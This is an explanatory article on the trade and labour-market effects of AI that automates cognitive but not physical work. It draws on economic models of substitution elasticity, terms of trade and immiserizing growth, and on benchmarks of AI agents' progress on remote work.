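# Which national economies win or lose if AI automates cognitive work but not physical work

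## What does it mean to automate cognition but not physical labour?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved fastest at work that people do on a computer, such as programming, bookkeeping, design and answering customers' questions. Robots that can lay bricks, cook or nurse the sick have developed more slowly. This difference matters for international trade because countries export different things. India sells programming and back-office work to foreign companies, Vietnam sells phones and shoes, Saudi Arabia sells oil and the Maldives sells beach holidays. A technology that makes computer work cheap will greatly change the price of some of these exports and barely affect others.

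Two scenarios help to separate changes that may arrive years apart. In *cognitive-only automation*, AI does most of the work that people can do remotely at a computer, while people still do the physical work with the excavators and factory machines they already have. In *full automation*, robots do most of the physical work too. Both are end points, and neither describes late 2026.

Economists have begun to build the same split into their models. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers find abstract reasoning easier than the seeing and moving that small children manage. The model rests on one equation for each task:

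X = L + Q/α

Let α be the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour on a task. For cognitive tasks, α settles at a fairly modest level. For physical tasks it stays far higher, and for some it is infinite, meaning that no amount of computing can replace the worker. A firm saves money by automating a task once α times the price of computing falls below the wage. Automating cognition but not physical labour means that most cognitive tasks have passed this threshold and few physical ones have. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also models AI taking over a growing share of cognitive work, in three scenarios that run to 2030.

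### The remote-work test

A task counts as cognitive if a person could do it remotely, and as physical if not, however much thought it takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses a strict version of this test in its analysis of remote work, requiring that someone be able to do the whole task from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. Surgery and arguing a case in court both take a great deal of thought but need a person in the room. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, therefore class them as physical, along with classroom teaching. An older classification in economics, which divides jobs into cognitive and manual, would have grouped surgeons with programmers.

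Whether teaching counts as cognitive work depends on how one applies the test of whether a job can be done remotely. *How many jobs can be done at home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that Americans could do 37% of jobs entirely at home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. The Economics Observatory points out that the 37% includes most teachers and some doctors, few of whom had ever worked from home to any extent. Dingel and Neiman were writing during a pandemic and wanted to know which jobs could continue at all. Schools did continue, but pupils learned less, and Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that districts with virtual lessons did significantly worse. If the remote version of a service is clearly inferior, it seems wrong to count the service as cognitive work.

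It also helps to apply the test to tasks and not to whole jobs. A teacher can write lesson plans and mark essays anywhere, but has to be in the classroom to keep thirty children working. A surgeon can read scans and plan the operation from a desk. (Some surgeons now operate from another city through a robot. That is still physical work, because a machine with arms has to stand beside the patient.)

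Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34% of tasks remotely. But people could do all five of the most important tasks remotely in only 13% of occupations, and all of the top three in only 18%. The labels had only a small check by hand, so the percentages are rough. If they are anywhere near right, automating only cognitive work would affect many more jobs than it would eliminate. It would also affect a larger share of domestic jobs in rich countries than in poor ones. When Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to 85 other countries, they found that the poorer ones had a smaller share of jobs that people could do from home.

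### How far AI had come by late 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measure of progress towards the cognitive-only scenario. It uses 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers give the same brief and files to an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision). Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

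In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. It completed projects worth $1,720, out of the $143,991 that the professionals' work had cost. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. By 9 November 2026, the date of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the best published score was 41.3%. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that score for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, compared with 17.9% for its immediate predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

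The top score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, but the best agent still fell short on more than half the projects. Mazeika and colleagues' index also excludes work that involves talking with the client or belonging to a team, such as call-centre conversations and project management. This omission matters for trade because offshoring firms sell a lot of both.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that AI can handle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the human times. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, according to this curve. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take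 a professional two hours, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its list in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Horizons have grown exponentially, doubling at a roughly steady interval, and METR had seen no sign of a slowdown. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the skills that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The doubling time is more certain than the length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than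 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even a horizon of eight hours, a full working day, does not mean that AI can do every job. METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a program can score. The professionals who set the times were also new to each task, more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the firm. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. In late 2026, then, AI was much closer to doing self-contained projects than whole jobs.

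### Some terms from trade economics

A country has a *comparative advantage* in a product if it gives up less of other things to make it than its trading partners do. Suppose a rich country and a poor one both need chairs and processed invoices. In a day, a worker in the rich country can make eight chairs or process four batches of invoices. A worker in the poor country can make one chair or process two batches. The rich country is better at both. But it gives up two chairs for every batch it processes, while the poor country gives up only half a chair, so the poor country has the comparative advantage in invoices.

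If the two countries trade one batch of invoices for one chair, a worker in the poor country can spend the day on invoices and swap them for two chairs, instead of spending it on carpentry and making one. The rich country gets each batch for one chair instead of two. Both countries are better off, even though nobody has become more productive.

How the countries divide the gain depends on their *terms of trade*, the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. If the price of a batch of processed invoices fell from one chair to three quarters of a chair, the poor country's terms of trade would fall by 25%. At half a chair, the country would no longer gain from trade, even though its workers processed invoices as fast as before, because they could do just as well making their own chairs.

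Economists call output *tradable* if people in one country can sell it to people in another. Invoice processing is tradable, but haircuts mostly are not. Among services, the remote-work test identifies nearly the same tasks, because work that someone can do from home can usually be done from abroad too, if language, licensing and data laws allow it. Cognitive-only automation therefore most affects the services that are easiest to trade internationally. Physical work reaches foreign customers in other ways. It can be part of an exported product, like the stitching in a shoe, or the worker can go to the customer, as Nepali builders do in Qatar, or the customer can come to the worker, as tourists do.

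Export figures can overstate what a country earns from its exports. If a factory sells a phone abroad for $500 and has paid $400 for imported parts, only $100 becomes wages, profits and taxes at home. That $100 is the *domestic value added*. A programming firm that bills a foreign client $500 may keep nearly all of it at home, because its main input is its own staff. If the firm replaces some of those staff with AI rented from abroad, its exports stay at $500 but its domestic value added falls.

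### The types of economy

The table sorts countries by their source of foreign income. *Offshoring* means moving work to another country, usually because wages there are lower. Much of this work is *business process outsourcing* (BPO), in which a company hires an outside firm to run its call centres, payroll or data entry. *Remittances* are money that people working abroad send home.

| Type | What it sells abroad | Main kind of work behind it | Examples |
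|---|---|---|---|
| Offshoring hub | BPO and programming for foreign firms | Cognitive | Philippines, India |
| Rich service exporter | Finance, software, legal and consulting work | Cognitive | United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Manufacturing economy | Factory goods | Physical, plus design and engineering | Vietnam, Germany |
| Resource exporter | Oil, gas, metals | Physical, with few workers per dollar earned | Saudi Arabia, Chile |
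| Tourism or remittance economy | Holidays, or the labour of citizens abroad | Physical | Maldives, Nepal |
| Farming economy | Crops, though many households eat much of what they grow | Physical | Ethiopia, Malawi |

Few countries fit a single row. The Philippines has call centres, but it also exports electronics and depends partly on money sent home by nurses, seafarers and domestic workers overseas. India is known for software, but more than two in five of its workers are in farming. Germany's machines are built in factories, but a good part of their price pays for engineering done on a computer. The United States sells almost everything on the list, as well as AI. In economies like these, automation can help some sectors and hurt others, so the overall effect depends more on the size of each sector than on which row the country is placed in.

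### Four meanings of "win" and "lose"

A country can gain or lose in *national income* (everything its residents earn, at home and from abroad), *consumption* (the goods and services its people can buy with that income), *employment*, and *position relative to other countries*. These four often move together, but they could diverge if cognitive work becomes cheap.

A hypothetical country has an income of 100 and spends all of it. It earns 10 of that from call centres that serve foreign firms, and it spends 15 on software, design and professional advice from abroad. AI then cuts the call-centre earnings to 6 and halves the price of the imported services. The workers who lose their jobs find no others for the time being, so national income drops to 96. But what the country used to buy for 100 now costs 92.5, so its 96 buys almost 4% more than before.

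The country has plainly lost on employment. If staff numbers follow revenue, two in five call-centre workers lose their jobs, and the saving on imported software goes to the people who were buying it, who may not include those workers. The country has also fallen behind a neighbour with the same imports but no call centres, which still earns 100 and can now buy about 8% more with it.

National income can also rise with little change in employment or consumption. If a boom in data centre construction pushed up the price of copper, a copper exporter's national income would rise at once. But mines need few extra workers to sell the same ore at a higher price, and if the government puts the money in a savings fund, consumption barely changes for years.

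Relative position is for some purposes a matter of pride, but it can also affect what a country can afford, because countries bid against each other for oil, metals and computer chips. If its neighbours have become richer faster and push those prices up, the country with the call centres could lose part of its 4% gain to more expensive imports.

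## What becomes scarce when cognitive work is cheap?

In the example of the country with call centres, AI halved the price of imported software and design, and no other price changed. Over a few years, other prices would change too. If architects' drawings become nearly free, more people can afford to plan a new house, but each house still needs bricklayers, and there are no more bricklayers than before. The price of bricklaying therefore rises, and how far depends on whether people can use cheap cognitive work in place of physical work or need the two together.

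### A model with two sectors

Kording and Marinescu model this for a single economy without foreign trade. The physical sector combines workers with machines, vehicles and buildings. The intelligence sector does the cognitive work, and combines workers with AI capital, meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Workers move freely between the sectors until both pay the same wage. The economy's total output, Y, depends on its physical output, P, and its cognitive output, I:

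Y = [aP^r + (1 − a)I^r]^(1/r)

The weight a reflects how much physical output matters. The number r determines the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The two inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1, as with cooks and recipes, and substitutes if it is above 1, as is sometimes the case with a video call and a business trip.

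Suppose that a is 0.5 and that P and I both start at 1, so total output is also 1. AI then raises cognitive output to 10, while physical output stays at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and total output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. Further growth in cognitive output can only shrink the 0.05, so total output can never more than double. If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5 and total output rises to about 4.33, with no limit as cognitive output grows.

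| Case | Total output | Cognitive share of income | Price of cognitive output | Price of physical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 1.82 | 9% | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| Elasticity 0.6 | 2.11 | 18% | 0.07 | 3.5 |
| Elasticity 2 | 4.33 | 76% | 0.66 | 2.1 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, an economy that produces ten times as much cognitive output spends a third as much on it in total. Farming's share of the economy also shrank as it became far more productive, and it now accounts for only 1–2% of US output. Epoch AI contrasts farming with British textiles in the Industrial Revolution, when powered looms and spinning machines cut costs and the industry's share of the economy grew.

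Kording and Marinescu call the levelling-off in the first case *intelligence saturation*. Kording illustrates it in *Intelligence saturation* with a baseball batter. A batter with a cleverer brain would predict the ball's path better but still couldn't reach some balls.

Physical output would grow while AI improved, but very slowly by comparison. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, which would bring it down to about a thousandth of its starting level in five years. The stock of machines, buildings and other capital that US firms use grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, which amounts to 18% over five years.

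### Why wages could rise and then fall

In this model, AI can spread by taking over tasks that people used to do or by being used more on tasks it already does. Only the first puts people out of work, and it has two opposing effects on wages.

The *scale effect* raises wages for physical work, because more cognitive output makes that work more valuable. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, give the example of a restaurant where AI handles the marketing and food purchasing, so the staff get more done. The *reallocation effect* lowers wages. People who lose cognitive jobs look for physical ones, and if there are no more kitchens or excavators than before, each extra worker adds less.

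In the baseline model, wages rise if total output grows by a bigger percentage than the physical sector's share of workers. If a wave of automation raises output by 6% and moves that share from 50% to 51.5%, a rise of 3%, wages go up by about 5%, because the model divides the three-point gap by its elasticity of 0.6. If output grows by only 3% and the share goes from 50% to 53%, wages fall by about 5%. These are real wages, so they already account for lower prices for cognitive services.

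The baseline simulation holds AI capital and physical capital fixed and gradually raises the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. Wages rise at first because output grows quickly and most people still have cognitive work to do. They fall later, when few cognitive tasks are left for people and most workers are in the physical sector. According to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*, Marinescu expects that wage growth may slow once AI does about a third of cognitive tasks. By the paper's own rough estimate, computers had automated perhaps 14% of these tasks by 2018.

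This rise and fall in wages partly reflects how the authors chose the model's parameters. No data determine two of the weights, and the paper's parameter list describes both as "set to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". One is the weight of physical output in the economy, which the authors set at 0.20. When they try 0.35, wages rise all the way to full automation of cognitive tasks. Doubling physical capital makes wages climb faster and peak higher.

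The fall in wages also depends on the amount of AI staying the same. In a second set of simulations, AI takes over all cognitive tasks within five years while AI capital keeps growing. If AI capital doubles every six months, there is about a thousand times as much after five years, and wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every 24 months, there is less than six times as much, and wages rise more slowly. Wages fall only if AI capital grows at this slower rate and the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical output is 1.33, which makes them substitutes. Even then, wages recover after AI has taken over the last cognitive task, and they can keep growing without limit.

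These versions seem more realistic than the baseline, since the amount of AI is unlikely to stay fixed while it takes over most office work. They also fit the argument in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that automation could be good for workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms them. If a system is barely cheaper than the clerk it replaces, the clerk still loses a job, but the system adds almost nothing to output that could raise anyone else's pay.

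### From desk jobs to physical jobs

Kording and Marinescu assume that workers are all alike and can change sectors at no cost, so a laid-off accountant can immediately become an electrician at an electrician's wage. Korinek and colleagues model the move as slow and difficult, using records of how Americans changed jobs between 2010 and 2019. They count management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive. Of the unemployed cognitive workers who found jobs, 19% found them outside cognitive work. The share was 10% for managers and professionals and 28% for sales and office workers.

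In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 33.6% higher. Nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. In the middle scenario, AI does about a fifth of cognitive work, and wages are 0.3% lower in cognitive occupations and 5.9% higher in the rest. The average wage rises in both scenarios, but in the extreme one a large share of income shifts from cognitive workers to people who already worked in other occupations.

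Korinek and colleagues' cognitive occupations include teachers and nurses, whose work is mostly physical by the remote-work test. An office clerk who retrains as a nurse therefore moves into physical work without leaving the cognitive group, so the 19% figure probably understates how often people move into physical work. This grouping also means that some workers in the losing group would be in demand.

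Automation can also affect pay within an occupation. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks and find that similar computerisation affected the two jobs' pay and employment differently. The effect depends on which tasks the machine does. If AI does the simple parts of a job, the people who remain do more expert work and can earn more, but if it does the expert parts, pay falls because almost anyone can do what is left.

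The share of workers in physical jobs is a fairly easy way to check whether the squeeze on those jobs has started. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, automation cannot lower wages unless it raises that share. They cite early US evidence that physical occupations such as food preparation had instead lost employment share, because firms that did not use AI were growing more slowly. But that evidence dates from early 2025, before AI agents could do much on their own.

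### Complements or substitutes?

Almost everything here depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured directly. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, the middle of a range of estimates for how easily US manufacturers can replace workers with machines. They reason that machines are more like a physical input and workers more like a cognitive one. The analogy is weak because most people on a factory floor do manual work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of developing economies, also points out that these estimates are for traditional capital, not AI. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 for substitution between tasks. That value originally comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and they note that other estimates are above 1.

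Kording and Marinescu offer several kinds of evidence that the returns to intelligence diminish. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. Research productivity has fallen by 8–10% a year, despite more scientists and better computers. Both are weak evidence of physical bottlenecks. The highest earners may owe their pay more to luck or connections, and research may be getting harder because scientists made the easier discoveries first.

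The history of computing is more relevant. The price of computing has halved about every two years for decades, yet information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth. That looks like saturation, but the bottleneck may instead have been human thought, since older computers still needed people to decide what to do with the results. AI would now supply that thought. The paper's evidence on AI is already dated. It includes a Danish study in which chatbots saved their users about 3% of their time, but a chatbot that helps an employee is a poor guide to the effect of an agent that does the whole project.

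Epoch AI argues for a much higher elasticity. When the pandemic sent about a third of American workers home in 2020, US output fell by only 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting a similar production function to US data gave an elasticity of 12.9, but Epoch AI warns against taking the exact number seriously. It also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily educated workers can replace less educated ones. Most were between 1 and 3, but correcting for publication bias suggested a value closer to 4.

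Epoch AI then multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, with AI doing the extra work, and lets half the displaced people move into other jobs. US output doubles with an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10.

The pandemic evidence does not really support the higher figure. An accountant working from home is doing the same cognitive work in a different place, which doesn't show that cognitive work can replace physical work such as bricklaying. The jobs that moved home were also the ones that could most easily do so. The comparison of educated and less educated workers is more relevant, but it counts surgeons as cognitive workers and data-entry clerks as physical workers.

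The elasticity might also be high for small changes and low for large ones. If AI makes films and games very cheap, a family might stay in more often and eat out less. It would give up the restaurant meals it valued least, but it would still have to buy food, repair the roof and look after a grandparent. As cognitive output gets cheaper, a growing share of the family's spending goes on things that films and games cannot replace. An elasticity below 1 therefore seems more likely for a change as large as cognitive-only automation.

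### Could physical tasks become virtual?

The strongest challenge to this view is that firms do not have to keep physical tasks as they are. Banks closed branches once customers could use an app. During the pandemic, doctors replaced some clinic visits with video calls. Cheap and capable AI would give firms a stronger reason to redesign other services similarly, and physical work that looks essential today might turn out to be unnecessary.

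Kording and Marinescu accept that this could happen, and that it would raise the elasticity over time. Total output would grow more, but workers would do worse during the automation because AI would also compete for the physical jobs they were moving into. In the simulations, wages at full automation are higher than at the start if the elasticity is 0.5, and much lower if it is 0.9. Kording and Marinescu suggest taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services during the transition.

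But redesign usually removes only part of the physical work. An online shop doesn't need a sales assistant, but it still needs a warehouse and a van. A video call can replace an in-person consultation with a doctor but not a hip operation. Some virtual versions are also worse, as remote school lessons were during the pandemic.

The worked example gives an idea of how much redesign could change. Suppose that firms redesigned so many services that the weight of physical output fell from 0.5 to 0.25. With the elasticity still at 0.5, unlimited cognitive output could then raise total output fourfold instead of twofold. That is a far richer economy, but it still has a ceiling, and physical output still sets it. (Better AI might also bring better robots, which would remove the ceiling in another way.)

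### What happens to prices

The direction of the price change is much more certain than its size. In the worked example, physical output becomes 100 times more expensive relative to cognitive output if the elasticity is 0.5, and about three times more expensive if it is 2.

Most products combine cognitive and physical work. Suppose a house costs $300,000, of which $30,000 pays for design, permits and other paperwork. AI cuts these costs by 90%, to $3,000, while builders and materials become 10% more expensive, going from $270,000 to $297,000. The house still costs $300,000. The same changes would reduce a $300 bookkeeping bill, made up of $270 for cognitive work and $30 for everything else, to $60.

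Workers receive only part of the gain from higher prices for physical output. If many former office workers move into construction, wages there may rise only a little, while the owners of land, quarries and excavators charge more. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of US income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, which includes the computers that AI runs on.

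Skilled manual workers are therefore scarce in such an economy, as are the sites, machines, energy and raw materials they use. If a country exports these and imports its software, its export prices would rise relative to its import prices.

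## How does cheap cognitive work change what countries gain from trade?

When software and office services become cheaper relative to everything else, countries that sell them lose and countries that buy them gain, by an amount that depends on how much they trade. The earlier call-centre example included a loss on exports and a gain on imports, but it left out AI's effect on the country's own productivity, which can matter more than the change in prices.

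### A two-part account of real income

A country's real income is the amount its people can buy with what they earn. Assume that trade is balanced, so the country spends exactly what it earns. For each product, let p be the world price, q the amount the country produces (minus what its firms use up as inputs) and c the amount its people consume. If Σ stands for the sum over all products, then spending equals income:

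Σpc = Σpq

Now let prices and quantities change slightly, with Δ standing for a small change. Both sides must change by the same amount:

Σp·Δc + Σc·Δp = Σp·Δq + Σq·Δp

Moving Σc·Δp to the right-hand side gives:

Σp·Δc = Σp·Δq + Σ(q − c)·Δp

Σp·Δc, the change in consumption at the old prices, is the change in real income. Σp·Δq, the change in production at the old prices, is the change in real GDP. The country's net exports of a product are q − c, which is negative if it imports the product.

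Real GDP grows if the country has more workers and machines or if it uses them more productively. *Hulten's theorem* gives the effect of productivity. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), productivity falls by 10% in a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending, and total output falls by a fiftieth. Baqaee and Farhi (2024), in *Networks, Barriers, and Trade*, prove a version for countries that trade. If prices at home reflect costs, and the amount of labour and capital stays the same, the change in real income as a share of GDP is:

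Σ(sales ÷ GDP) × productivity gain + Σ(net exports ÷ GDP) × change in world price

The *productivity effect* includes every home industry, and the *price effect* includes every traded product. An industry's sales are the right weight because higher productivity gives it more output from all its inputs, including those it buys from other firms. For small changes, moving workers between industries makes no difference, because the last worker in one industry adds about as much as they would in another.

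Progress abroad changes only the price effect. Baqaee and Farhi show that it leaves a country's real GDP unchanged but changes what its people can buy. People in an offshoring hub could therefore become poorer even if its real GDP held steady.

### Three invented economies

If AI halves the world price of cognitive services and each country initially keeps trading the same quantities, an offshoring hub whose net exports of these services equal 8% of GDP loses 4% of GDP. A manufacturing economy with net imports of 3% gains 1.5%. A rich service economy that sells as much as it buys neither gains nor loses, provided that its exports and imports fall in price equally.

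Firms in these countries can also use AI to produce the same services with fewer workers, which saves labour on everything they sell, both at home and abroad. The hub's cognitive industry has sales worth 20% of GDP, 8% abroad and 12% at home. If it saves 10% of its labour, and those workers find equally valuable work elsewhere, the hub gains 2% of GDP and its overall loss shrinks to 2%. The table shows the same calculation for all three economies. All figures are percentages of GDP except the labour savings in the headings.

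| Economy | Net exports of cognitive services | Sales of its cognitive industry | Income change, no labour saved | Income change, 10% saved | Income change, 50% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshoring hub | 8 | 20 | −4 | −2 | +6 |
| Manufacturing economy | −3 | 15 | +1.5 | +3 | +9 |
| Rich service economy | 0 | 30 | 0 | +3 | +15 |

The hub breaks even if it saves 20% of its labour, because 20% of 20 is 4. This is enough despite the 50% fall in price because more than half of the hub's output goes to customers at home, who benefit from the lower price. If the hub exported everything, it would have to save 50% of its labour to break even.

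In the last column, the price of cognitive services and the labour needed to produce them both fall by half in all three countries. Each country then gains half of what it used to spend on these services for its own use. That spending was 12% of GDP in the hub, 18% in the manufacturing economy and 30% in the rich one. The hub's exports bring in half as much but also take half as much labour to produce, so they no longer affect the result. The hub gains less than the other two because it uses fewer of these services itself.

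These savings are what remains after paying for the AI. If the AI supplier is foreign, as in the *Burning the Bridge* (2026) model, part of the saving leaves the country.

Growing demand also helps the hub. If clients abroad demand enough extra cognitive work that its price falls by only 30%, the hub loses 2.4% of GDP from the lower price instead of 4%.

### If displaced workers find no other work

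The table assumes that everyone who loses a job finds an equally valuable one. When the hub saves 50% of its labour, it frees workers who used to produce 10% of GDP. If none of them find work, the productivity effect disappears and the hub again loses 4%. If 40% of them find equally valuable jobs, the hub breaks even.

Economists have studied this problem in trade for decades. *Burning the Bridge* builds on Brecher's 1974 work, in which a wage floor leaves some workers unemployed. It also cites a 2021 model by Gilbert and Oladi, in which technology that eliminates labour can reduce output and welfare if manufacturing wages are distorted.

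Higher sales abroad are worth most to a country whose workers have few other jobs to move to. If foreign clients buy twice as much at half the price, the hub still earns 8% of GDP from exports and keeps all its export staff. If none of the workers who used to serve customers at home find new jobs, the hub then breaks even, because those customers save 6% of GDP and the workers lose the same amount in earnings.

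### Large price changes

The cost of running an AI system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, according to a Stanford report cited by Econlib, an economics website. The price of a finished service falls much less because it includes other costs, but even a halving is large enough to make the account inaccurate.

The main reason is that countries change how much they trade as prices change. The manufacturing economy buys more services as they become cheaper, so it gains more than 1.5%. The hub can move workers into other industries, so it loses less than 4%. If the price of services falls far enough, the hub can start importing the services it used to export.

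The earlier example with chairs and invoices, in which a worker in the poor country can make one chair or process two batches of invoices a day, shows how this could happen. Suppose people spend half their income on chairs and half on invoice processing. A simple measure of their real income is the square root of the product of the number of chairs and the number of batches they consume.

| Price of a batch, in chairs | What the worker produces | What the worker consumes | Real income |
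|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 batches | 1 chair, 1 batch | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 batches or 1 chair | 0.5 chairs, 1 batch | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 1 chair | 0.5 chairs, 2 batches | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1 chair | 0.5 chairs, 5 batches | 1.58 |

This country does worst if the price of invoice processing falls by exactly half, which wipes out its gains from trade. If the price falls further, the worker makes chairs and buys invoice processing from abroad, and real income recovers. Real income returns to its original level when the price has fallen 75%, and is 58% above that level when the price has fallen 90%.

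This recovery depends on clerks becoming carpenters at no cost and on foreigners wanting the chairs. A real country could take years to build another export industry, and its people would be poorer in the meantime. But the example shows that a bigger fall in price is not always worse for an exporter.

### Does a lower price bring in more revenue?

The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which sales volume rises when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises revenue if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. The hub starts with export revenue of 8% of GDP. If the price halves and the elasticity is 0.5, volume rises by 41% and revenue falls to 5.7%. With an elasticity of 1, volume doubles and revenue stays at 8%. With an elasticity of 1.5, volume almost triples and revenue rises to 11.3%.

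If each worker also produces twice as much, employment in the export industry changes by the same percentage as revenue, falling by 29% in the first case and rising by 41% in the last. A hub with few other jobs therefore has a lot to gain from elastic demand.

The price elasticity of demand probably differs a lot between services. A company needs one payslip per employee per month, and it won't order more because payroll processing has become cheaper. Lower prices would increase demand for software, because many useful programs are too expensive to write.

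*The Muddles over Outsourcing* (Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan) describes a Virginia company that, in the early years of offshoring, wanted to write software to help biotech firms use new research on the human genome. The project was not profitable at American wages. It became viable once the company's Indian subsidiary did most of the coding, and the company came to employ six engineers in the United States for each one in India. The paper also argues that telephone directory enquiries would have nearly disappeared in the United States if foreign call centres had not made the service cheaper. In both cases, a lower price created or preserved work. But the examples were chosen to make a point, so they do not show how common such cases are.

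Econlib argues that demand for computing power rises faster than its cost falls, which would mean an elasticity above 1, but it gives no estimate. A client who uses more computing power also does not necessarily hire more bookkeepers in Manila.

Demand for one country's services is also more elastic than demand for the service as a whole. If call centres in Manila cut their prices, they can win customers from Bangalore even if the world makes no more calls. But that doesn't work if Bangalore cuts its prices too. When all offshoring hubs cut prices together, their sales depend on how much total demand responds, and clients can meet some of that demand by using AI systems directly.

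### How a country's own progress can make it poorer

If demand is inelastic enough, a country can become poorer by becoming more productive. In *Immiserizing Growth*, Bhagwati (1958) worked out when this happens, assuming two countries, two products, full employment and growth in only one of the countries.

In his test, the price of the growing country's exports falls until its higher output leaves its people only as well off as they were before. If the country would then want to import more than the rest of the world is willing to supply at that price, its exports have to become cheaper still, and growth has made it worse off.

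At least one of two conditions must hold for this to happen:

- Foreign demand for the country's exports is inelastic, so that selling more of them brings in less.
- Growth pulls so many workers and other resources into the export industry that the country makes less of what it imports, even before prices change.

The country is also more likely to lose if it makes little of what it imports, if its consumers keep buying imports when their prices rise, and if its producers cannot easily switch to making those goods.

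*Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (Samuelson, 2004) gives a numerical example in which Chinese workers become four times as productive at making the product China exports. If people everywhere always spend half their income on each of two products, China's real income doubles from 100 to 200. But if the elasticity of substitution between the products is 0.5, the relative price of China's export falls to a sixteenth of its earlier level and China's real income drops from 100 to 64. Kording and Marinescu's model of cognitive and physical output uses a similar elasticity, 0.6.

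A small economy that depends on call centres and imports its fuel and machinery would meet several of Bhagwati's conditions. But it is probably too small to change the world price by itself, which is the most important condition. If it refused to use AI, the price would still fall as other countries adopted it, and the economy would face the lower price without the productivity gain. Immiserising growth is therefore a danger for offshoring hubs as a group, but it gives no single hub a good reason to avoid AI. It also seems to be relatively rare in practice, according to *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others* (2007).

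### How progress abroad can make a country poorer

Samuelson's main argument is about progress in another country. He imagines a United States with 100 workers and a China with 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of product 1 or 0.5 units of product 2. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of product 1 or 0.2 units of product 2. Without trade, American real income is 0.5 per person. With free trade, the United States makes only product 1, China makes only product 2, and American real income per person doubles to 1.0.

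Chinese workers then become 16 times as productive in product 1, which America exports. In both countries, making a unit of product 2 now means giving up four units of product 1, so neither can gain from trade. American income falls back to 0.5. Americans are as productive as before and all still have jobs, but they lose all their earlier gains from trade for as long as the new technology lasts.

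The loss can occur even when trade grows. In a version of the model with three products, both countries make the third one at first. When China's productivity in that product doubles, the United States stops making it and imports all of it. Trade increases, but American real income falls by 20.6%.

If China had improved at making product 2 instead, the United States would have gained, because it would have paid less for its imports. Improvements in AI put countries that import software and office services in this better position, and countries that export them in the worse one. Samuelson's example was the telephone staff in South Dakota who answered questions about his credit card until his bank moved the work to Bombay. If AI takes over those calls, India will be in the worse position, as the United States was in his model.

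The country as a whole loses in this case, so its government cannot fully compensate the losers by taxing the winners, as Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. However, Samuelson did not recommend tariffs, because he thought they often hurt the country that imposes them.

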